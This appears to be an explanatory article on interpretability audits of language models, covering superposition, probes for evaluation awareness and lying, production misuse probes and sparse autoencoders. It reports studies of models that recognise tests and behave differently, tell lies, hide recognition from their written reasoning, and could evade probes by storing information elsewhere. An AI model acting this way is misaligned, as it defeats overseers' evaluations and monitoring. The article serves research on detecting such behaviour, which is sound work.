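# Inspecting the Internal States of Large Neural Networks: What Audits Can Show, and What Changes with Scale

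## Internal states, and the three kinds of claim an audit can make

An interpretability audit examines a neural network from the inside. A network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. An auditor can save these numbers and study them to try to learn what the network represents, why it produced a particular output, or whether it is doing something that its outputs do not reveal. This requires white-box access, which means access to the activations or to the weights (the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards). An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, including any reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

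Most such audits concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers often ask whether a model recognises that it is being tested, a capacity they call evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better than it does in ordinary use, the result is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. The model's output may never mention the test, so researchers have looked for signs of recognition in its activations.

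### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two types. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

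*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running list of numbers at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream can have hundreds of dimensions (numbers per token) in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

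An MLP layer multiplies the stream's list by a matrix of weights, which gives one number for each of the layer's hidden units, or neurons. It then passes each number through a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix turns the result into the list that the layer adds to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

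Software can record all of this exactly. In an imaginary model with 50 MLP layers and a stream of 5,000 dimensions, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 250 million numbers in the stream, counted once per MLP layer, and a billion neuron activations. None of these numbers is labelled. Training adjusted the weights to improve the network's predictions and kept whatever internal organisation helped, so nobody chose a particular place for the network to put "this is a test". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people who look inside see "vast matrices of billions of numbers" whose workings are not obvious.

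There is no particular reason to expect the individual numbers in the residual stream to be meaningful. Rotating the stream's space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, would produce a model with identical behaviour but different numbers. Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the division into neurons matters to the computation.

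### Neurons, features and superposition

Some neurons have a plain meaning, but many do not. Polysemantic neurons, for example, respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A neuron in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an auditor who sees it fire learns little about the input.

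Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, and the usual working assumption models it as a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across many neurons. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where each **d** is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the present input, and **b** is a constant. The assumption has a good deal of evidence behind it, but the word "feature" still has no satisfactory formal definition, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers.

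The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why neurons come out polysemantic. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three concepts: Korean text, citations and HTTP requests. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so the three concepts share the plane as evenly as possible, at 120 degrees to one another:

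Korean = (1, 0), citation = (−0.5, 0.87), HTTP = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a concept back, the network multiplies the stored pair of numbers by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. Each concept gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on the two others, and these unwanted −0.5 readings are called interference.

| Present in the input | Stored pair | Readings (Korean, citation, HTTP) | Readings after ReLU |
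|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Citation | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, ReLU removes the interference and the concept is read exactly. With two present, each is read at half strength. With all three present, they cancel, and the activations are the same as for an empty input. The scheme is useful only when the concepts are sparse (rarely present). If each appears independently in one input in a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. Both neurons are polysemantic even when the concepts are sparse. The first, for example, takes a nonzero value for each of the three concepts.

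Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it represented more of them, but they interfered with each other. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle above, in which each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so the hypothesis is one of several explanations for them.

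### Recordable, describable, predictable

People who call a network "inspectable" may have any of three things in mind, and growth in the size of networks affects them differently.

A network is recordable if an auditor can save its activations. An auditor who has the weights can do this for a network of any size. Larger networks need more compute and storage, but every value in them can still be read. The usual obstacle is legal or commercial, since a company may decline to give outsiders white-box access.

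A stronger property is being describable, which means that somebody can put into words what the recorded numbers represent. This gets much harder as networks grow, because there are more things to describe and overlapping directions hide them from simple inspection. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of 2024, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the description covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

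The most demanding sense is predictable. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A complete list of features would not be enough, because one also needs to know how they affect each other, and superposition obscures those connections too. In the triangle, the weights link "Korean" to the reading for "citation" with a strength of −0.5, although nothing in the task relates the two. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such accidental links a central issue in moving from explaining one example to reasoning about a model as a whole. Auditors could therefore record a network fully and describe most of it, yet still fail to predict its behaviour on a new input.

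### Claims of presence

Audit findings come in three kinds, which need different evidence. The most modest is a claim of presence, that the model represents X at a particular layer and position in the text. To support it, an auditor has to show that a detector can read X from the model's activations on inputs that weren't used to build the detector, and that nothing simpler than X explains its success.

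Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took such a reading from six models, each with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, or weights, that are publicly available. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or to "an AI evaluator". They recorded the residual stream at the last token and averaged the differences across the pairs to get a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activation points along that direction. A detector like this, which reads a property from activations, is called a probe.

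Recall, false positive rate and AUROC measure how well a probe works. Suppose a model recognised a test in three of five conversations, and a probe scores those three at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the other two at 0.5 and 0.1. An auditor who flags every score above 0.45 finds two of the three real cases, a recall of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the other two conversations, a false positive rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.55 leaves the recall unchanged and lowers the false positive rate to zero. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen conversation in which the model didn't recognise a test. The probe ranks five of the six such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

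Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 on held-out prompts at the best layer of every model. Random directions did worse, so the separation is more than a generic property of activations. The separation also depends on layer and position, so a presence claim has to name both. In the largest model, for example, last-token readings had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but were close to chance afterwards.

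However, the direction may track something that merely accompanies testing, because the test prompts came from a benchmark and the ordinary prompts from real chats, which differ in style as well as purpose. The earlier *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checked its probes against crude classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied the wording that announces a test or an ordinary conversation across 36 combinations, while keeping the task text identical to the byte. On four models of one family, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82 depending on the wording. A direction built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Noël criticises the measuring method and leaves open whether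 models represent being tested. The criticism applies most strongly to comparisons between models, but any presence claim needs to be tested with several wordings and a control for surface form before "evaluation" is a fair name for what the probe detects.

Even a well-controlled probe of this type sorts prompts by where they came from, so it doesn't show whether the model treated a particular benchmark question as a test or as an ordinary request.

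### Claims of cause

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request during a safety test, and the probe classifies the prompt as a test. This result does not support the conclusion that the model refused because it recognised the test. The model might have recognised the test without this affecting its response, and it might refuse the same request from anybody.

To support a causal claim, that X produced this behaviour, the auditor must intervene by changing the activation during a run and watching the output. Sharkey and colleagues give a simple example: take activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For the refusal, the auditor would remove the "test" signal, leave the prompt unchanged, and check whether the refusal disappears. A change of equal size in an unrelated direction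 should not remove the refusal.

The evaluation-awareness results show how much the two claims can differ. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each output showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. Across prompts, the probe's score barely correlated with these ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction's. They also added the probe's direction to the residual stream during generation in four models, which raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, but adding a signal at an artificial strength does not establish that its natural strength caused any particular output. The result also does not establish an effect on refusals, which are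 a different behaviour from remarks about testing.

### Claims of absence

The claim people most want from a safety audit, that nothing of kind X is there, is also the hardest to support. A low reading on the "test" probe may mean that the model has not recognised the test, but it is equally consistent with the model representing that recognition along another direction, at another layer or later in its answer. Overlapping features can even cancel to zero, as the bottom row of the table above shows.

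Elhage and colleagues explain that directly showing a feature is absent would require a way to list every feature in the network and check that it isn't there. They add that "there is no deception feature" is the wrong claim to test, since a model that represents the world will represent deception, just as a model trained on text about AI research will presumably represent safety tests. The useful claim is narrower, such as that deception features play no part in certain computations. That claim concerns both absence and cause, and no one has a complete list of features for a large model.

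The alternative is to measure how often the instrument finds X when X is known to be there. If this rate, the recall, is high, a negative reading is some evidence that X is absent, and how strong that evidence is can be treated as a statistical question. Evaluation awareness shows why this measurement is necessary. The most common instrument is black-box and counts how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked after the interaction, however, the newer model identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for the older one, so the fall in spontaneous mentions was not evidence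 that recognition had declined.

White-box instruments might fill the gap, but testing them requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model recognised a test. To obtain such labels, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep all mention of tests out of its reasoning. The sign behaved largely as intended, appearing in 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests and in 94.3% once the instructions stated that the interaction was an evaluation. They then tried to predict the sign from activations that preceded it, using ten probes, 22 readouts of the Jacobian lens (which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later) and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods predicted the sign reliably, although Donnelly and colleagues consider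 the setting easy in several respects.

They had fitted every instrument to the original model, before the training with the section sign, so that none could simply learn what the sign meant. An instrument fitted to the altered model might do better, but an auditor of a commercial model has no section sign to use for fitting. Until somebody shows better recall without one, a low reading from these tools is weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test.

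## Training a probe and reading its error rates

Auditors usually use probes to support a claim that something is present in a network's internal states. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer contributes. Heidari and colleagues averaged differences between paired prompts, but an auditor can instead fit a probe to labelled examples. Much recent work of this kind tries to distinguish a model's lies from its honest replies.

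### From labels to a score

The first step in training a probe is to get labelled examples. Labelling lies takes some care, because a false statement is a lie only if the model has the right answer available. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses labels from Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies and honest replies from open models (Kretschmar et al., 2025). In the part used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, for instance that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it gets right under neutral prompts. If the model was told to deceive but answered correctly, the reply counts as honest.

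The auditor then runs each transcript through the model and saves the residual stream at one or more layers. A reply has many tokens and therefore many lists of numbers, which the auditor reduces to a single list **h**, for example by averaging them. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a lie from this list:

P(lie | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here **w** holds one weight for each number in **h**, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. For a toy activation **h** = (2, −1), with weights **w** = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe's estimated probability of a lie is 82%.

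Fitting the probe means finding the **w** and b that minimize the total loss over the training examples. If p is the probe's probability that a reply was a lie, the loss for one example is −ln p when the reply was a lie and −ln(1 − p) when it was honest. The loss for the toy reply is 0.20 if it was a lie and 1.70 if it was honest. Auditors usually add a penalty on large weights. With 5,000 dimensions and a few hundred examples, some set of weights will separate the training data under almost any labelling, so a perfect score on those data is not evidence that the probe can detect lies.

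A probe also has to be tested on statements it did not see in training. Liars' Bench contains between 6 and 12 replies to each statement, so a probe could do well by memorising statements if replies to the same one appeared in both the training and test data. Goyal and colleagues therefore put all the replies to a given statement in the same set. A harder test uses a different kind of lie from those in the training data.

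Finally, the auditor chooses a threshold above which a reply gets a flag. The default of 0.5 can give erratic results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used it for a logistic probe on Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. At the deeper of the two layers tested, the probe caught 99% of the lies in one part of Liars' Bench, 10% in another and almost none in a third. Companies that monitor live traffic set the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

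### Layers, tokens and probe size

Alain and Bengio observed that classes become easier to separate with a linear probe at each layer deeper into a network, and explained this as an indirect consequence of training the last layer to separate them. Developers do not train language models to classify their own replies as lies or honest answers, so the last layer has no such advantage for a lie detector. Moustafa and colleagues compared layers 20% and 66% of the way through Mistral Small. Using the deeper layer raised the logistic probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies that the model told about itself, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. They tried only these two depths and ran no significance tests, but a difference of that size makes it hard to recommend one depth for every purpose.

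A probe that reads several layers together avoids the need to choose one, but it has more weights to fit. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into a single list, which a probe used to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes that read fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

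The choice of tokens matters most when the text is long. Reading only the last token takes little compute, and attention layers may have moved information from the rest of the text into it. Averaging over all tokens reduces noise in a short reply but can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose ten harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 990 tokens in a prompt score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues found this failure in prompts of up to a million tokens, where a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of attacks.

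Taking the highest-scoring token has the opposite weakness, because a very long harmless prompt is likely to have a few tokens that score high by chance. One probe of this type flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

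Scoring a conversation while the model is still writing creates a related problem. The label covers the whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe to give high scores to the harmless opening of an exchange that turns dangerous later. Cunningham and colleagues smoothed the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each token by the exponential of its smoothed score. Tokens that look harmless therefore add very little to the loss compared with a confident false alarm.

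A linear probe tests whether a single direction separates the two classes. A small neural network can detect more complicated patterns, but a sufficiently large one might compute the property from simpler information, so its success is weaker evidence that the model represents the property. In lie detection, Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent improvement from a probe that could multiply pairs of activations, or from replacing the activations with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many rarely active parts.

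### What access, data and probe size are worth

Goyal and colleagues estimated the value of three resources that an auditor of a commercial model may have to negotiate for: access to the model, labelled transcripts and parameters in the probe. They varied all three together, using four open models, Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). At the lowest level of access, the probe received the user's question and the text of the reply. The next level added eight numbers summarising the probabilities the model assigned to the reply's tokens. Further levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting 97% of the way through the network and working back to 20%. The number of transcripts ranged from 100 to 3,000, and the size of the probe from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. They repeated every combination 64 times with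 different samples and starting weights.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four models with the largest probe.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| + token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| + hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| + five further hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Across the experiments, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Using 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave slightly better results than using 3,000 transcripts without one. An auditor who can obtain a single layer therefore gets most of the benefit of access on this task. The results do not show that the layer nearest the output is the best one, however, because each further layer was tested only in combination with the earlier ones. Any of the further layers might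 have done as well alone.

Probe size hardly mattered. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger improved performance by at most 0.035, and plain logistic regression did about as well as the best neural probe in almost every case.

Mistral was the exception. With 3,000 transcripts, the token probabilities raised its AUROC by 0.09, about as much as adding the first hidden layer did afterwards, and the layer 60% of the way through still added more than 0.01. More data could also make up for missing access. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. An access rule calibrated on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

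Goyal and colleagues caution that their scores are lower bounds, because they tried a limited set of probe designs and other methods might do better with the same resources. Their own baseline supports this. To keep the probes small, they used a random projection to compress each activation to 256 numbers, and their best neural probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Mistral's compressed activations. Logistic regression on the uncompressed activations from the layer nearest the output reached 0.994, and adding the other five layers raised that only to 0.997. Much of what the other layers contributed on Mistral may therefore have been information lost in compression.

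### Lies of another kind

These are lower bounds for lies that resemble the training examples. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes, without refitting, on three other parts of Liars' Bench. In one, the model claims the opposite of how it describes itself under neutral prompts, for example that it is selfish. In another, a user announces a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the third, the model answers such a question with a different letter from the one it chooses in a neutral setting. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

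| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False self-description | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| The same, counting only replies that deny knowledge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| Choosing a different answer | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |

More training data and fuller access to the model did not reliably help. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 slightly lowered the average score on new lies at every hidden layer, although it raised scores in four of the eleven combinations in the table. On Llama and Mistral, probes that used only text and token probabilities did better on the changed answers than probes with full access. Goyal and colleagues suspect that using hidden layers and additional data fits the probe more closely to one kind of lie.

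Moustafa and colleagues obtained a worse result with different training data, which included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. On denials of hazardous knowledge, their logistic probe's AUROC was 0.13 at the deeper layer of Mistral Small, so an honest reply outscored a lie in 87% of pairs. They report that the original Liars' Bench work found much the same on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.12. The information was apparently present in Mistral Small, because a probe that they trained on half of these examples, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, reached 0.95 on the other half. An auditor could not repair the first probe by reversing its scores, because the reversed probe would fail on the self-descriptions, where the original scored 0.84. The table gives 0.68 for the same model and the same kind of lie, which suggests that even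 whether a probe tends to score lies above or below honest replies depends on how the auditor trained it.

Other recent results are similarly uneven. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on Llama 3.3 for any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but a probe trained on another set of lies scored about 0.28 on them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes probes that score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become fragile when the data shift, and tests for the causes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues provide more hopeful evidence. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes in 2025 on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in cases where a model deceived without being told to, for instance about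 insider trading. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) calls the results strong in several settings but not yet robust.

A broader training set seems to help if it contains the kind of lie that the auditor will meet. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports high scores on every dataset after training on all of them, so some directions do work for many kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues tested on kinds of lie that were missing from their added training data, and the full mixture was never the best choice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or token pooling. Selecting the best single probe for all purposes raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception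 raised it by 0.108, although those matches were chosen after seeing the results. An auditor therefore has to say in advance which lies the probe is for and test it on those.

### Confounds and unused information

We would expect a probe to transfer poorly if it had learned something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. Goyal and colleagues never gave their probe the text of the system prompt, but the model had processed that prompt before replying, so its activations could contain traces of the instruction to deceive. A probe that detected the instruction would score well in training but fail on lies that nobody had requested. Goyal and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, and note that on Llama the probe transferred best to false self-descriptions, where the system prompt may also tell the model to lie.

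Wording can mislead in the same way. In the test on hazardous knowledge, every lie is a denial, while many honest replies say "yes", so a probe that detected only denials would seem to detect lies. When Goyal and colleagues kept only the replies that deny knowledge, Qwen's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62, though the second figure is rough because only 47 of those replies were honest. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the examples. The score was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, and success that early in a network is a reason to suspect a surface cue.

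Some of these confounds are easy to check for. An auditor can train a second classifier on the text alone and report how much the activations add. For the lies in Goyal and colleagues' training set, text alone gave an AUROC of 0.86, so the activations added far less than the probe's 0.99 suggests. The auditor can also build test pairs in which the honest reply and the lie use the same words. Neither check would catch a hidden instruction in the system prompt, so the test data should include lies that arise without one.

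Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, because the residual stream can carry information that no later layer uses. For example, a model that is adding two numbers in a French prompt will probably carry the information that the prompt is French, and a probe could read it, although the sum doesn't depend on the language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats a successful probe as correlational evidence that the activations contain information about a property. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that success at detecting deception doesn't guarantee success at controlling it, so a causal claim still needs an intervention. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, the model may come to store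 the same information where the probe doesn't measure it.

### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a probe without any of these faults can produce mostly false alarms. In the training and test data of Goyal and colleagues, lies made up between 41% and 60% of the transcripts for each model. In ordinary use they may be far rarer. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe would correctly flag 95 replies and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

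| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The probe raises 10,094 flags and 95 of them are right, which is 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of replies that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

On a test set that is half lies, 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in the example, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false flag per 10,500 honest replies. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common lies are. An auditor who wants to rely on individual flags has to know the false positive rate at the threshold in use, and needs a large number of honest replies to measure a rate that small.

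### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published error rates for probes built for commercial use. These probes are designed to detect misuse by users, so their results do not show how well a company could detect lies by a model. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the probe they selected with a simple linear probe that averages over tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests.

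| Test set | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attacks | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 97% | 1% | 94% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 74% | 37% | 86% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 98% | 30% | 91% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 58% | 52% | 79% |
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
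| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |

A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's safeguards. These rates come from test sets that Kramár and colleagues assembled, and rates on live traffic may differ. A single recall figure is of little use, because the selected probe caught nearly all the attacks in long prompts but little more than half of those that a model had disguised as stories. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms.

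Such a probe is worth running because it is cheap. It uses activations that the model computes anyway, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. A company can therefore run it on everything and send only the doubtful cases to a more expensive classifier. When they sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

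In the earlier example, a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would keep about 90 of the 95 correct flags and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with those of a separate language-model classifier, so a probe and a language model make a better pair than two language models.

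Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works this way. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. That share includes any genuine attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure, because somebody would have to find the harmful exchanges that the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues used deliberate attacks instead. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

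## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can train a probe only for a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation of the original model from a few of them. The auditor then works out what each direction responds to. Researchers hoped this would undo superposition and produce something close to a list of a model's concepts. They obtained millions of directions, many easy to describe, but later tests have made it less clear how many match anything the original model uses.

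### From activation to sparse code

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation **x** from the model under study and computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + cᵢ).

Here **w**ᵢ holds the encoder's weights for entry i, and cᵢ is a constant. After ReLU most entries are zero, and the few that remain form the sparse code. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from this code with the same kind of sum that Bricken and colleagues used to define features:

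**x̂** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d**ᵢ is the direction of one entry. Researchers usually call the entries "features", although it is an open question for any given entry whether the model represents such a thing. Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, scaled by λ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each f in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every f and lengthening every direction to compensate.

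The network with two neurons and three concepts from the first section is a small example. Its directions were (1, 0) for Korean, (−0.5, 0.87) for citations and (−0.5, −0.87) for HTTP requests. Suppose an SAE with three entries has learned exactly these directions for both its encoder and decoder, its constants are zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Present in the input | Activation | Sparse code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
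|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two concepts are present, the SAE identifies both but loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. When all three are present, their contributions cancel, so a code with no active features reconstructs the activation perfectly and has zero loss, even though it misses all three concepts.

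Training would make the Korean entry in the first row slightly weaker than 1. At a strength of 0.95, the squared error would rise to 0.0025 but the penalty would fall to 0.095, for a lower total of 0.0975. The penalty therefore pushes all strengths below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with a design called TopK, which keeps the k largest readings for each token and replaces the rest with zero. Since k fixes the number of active entries in advance, TopK needs no penalty and trains on the reconstruction error alone.

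A transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse code. It decomposes what the layer computes, whereas an SAE decomposes the activations at one point in the network. Templeton and colleagues would have preferred this kind of decomposition, but they believe that large models spread many features over several layers, which a single-layer transcoder would handle badly. They applied SAEs to the residual stream instead, partly because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers.

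### From direction to label

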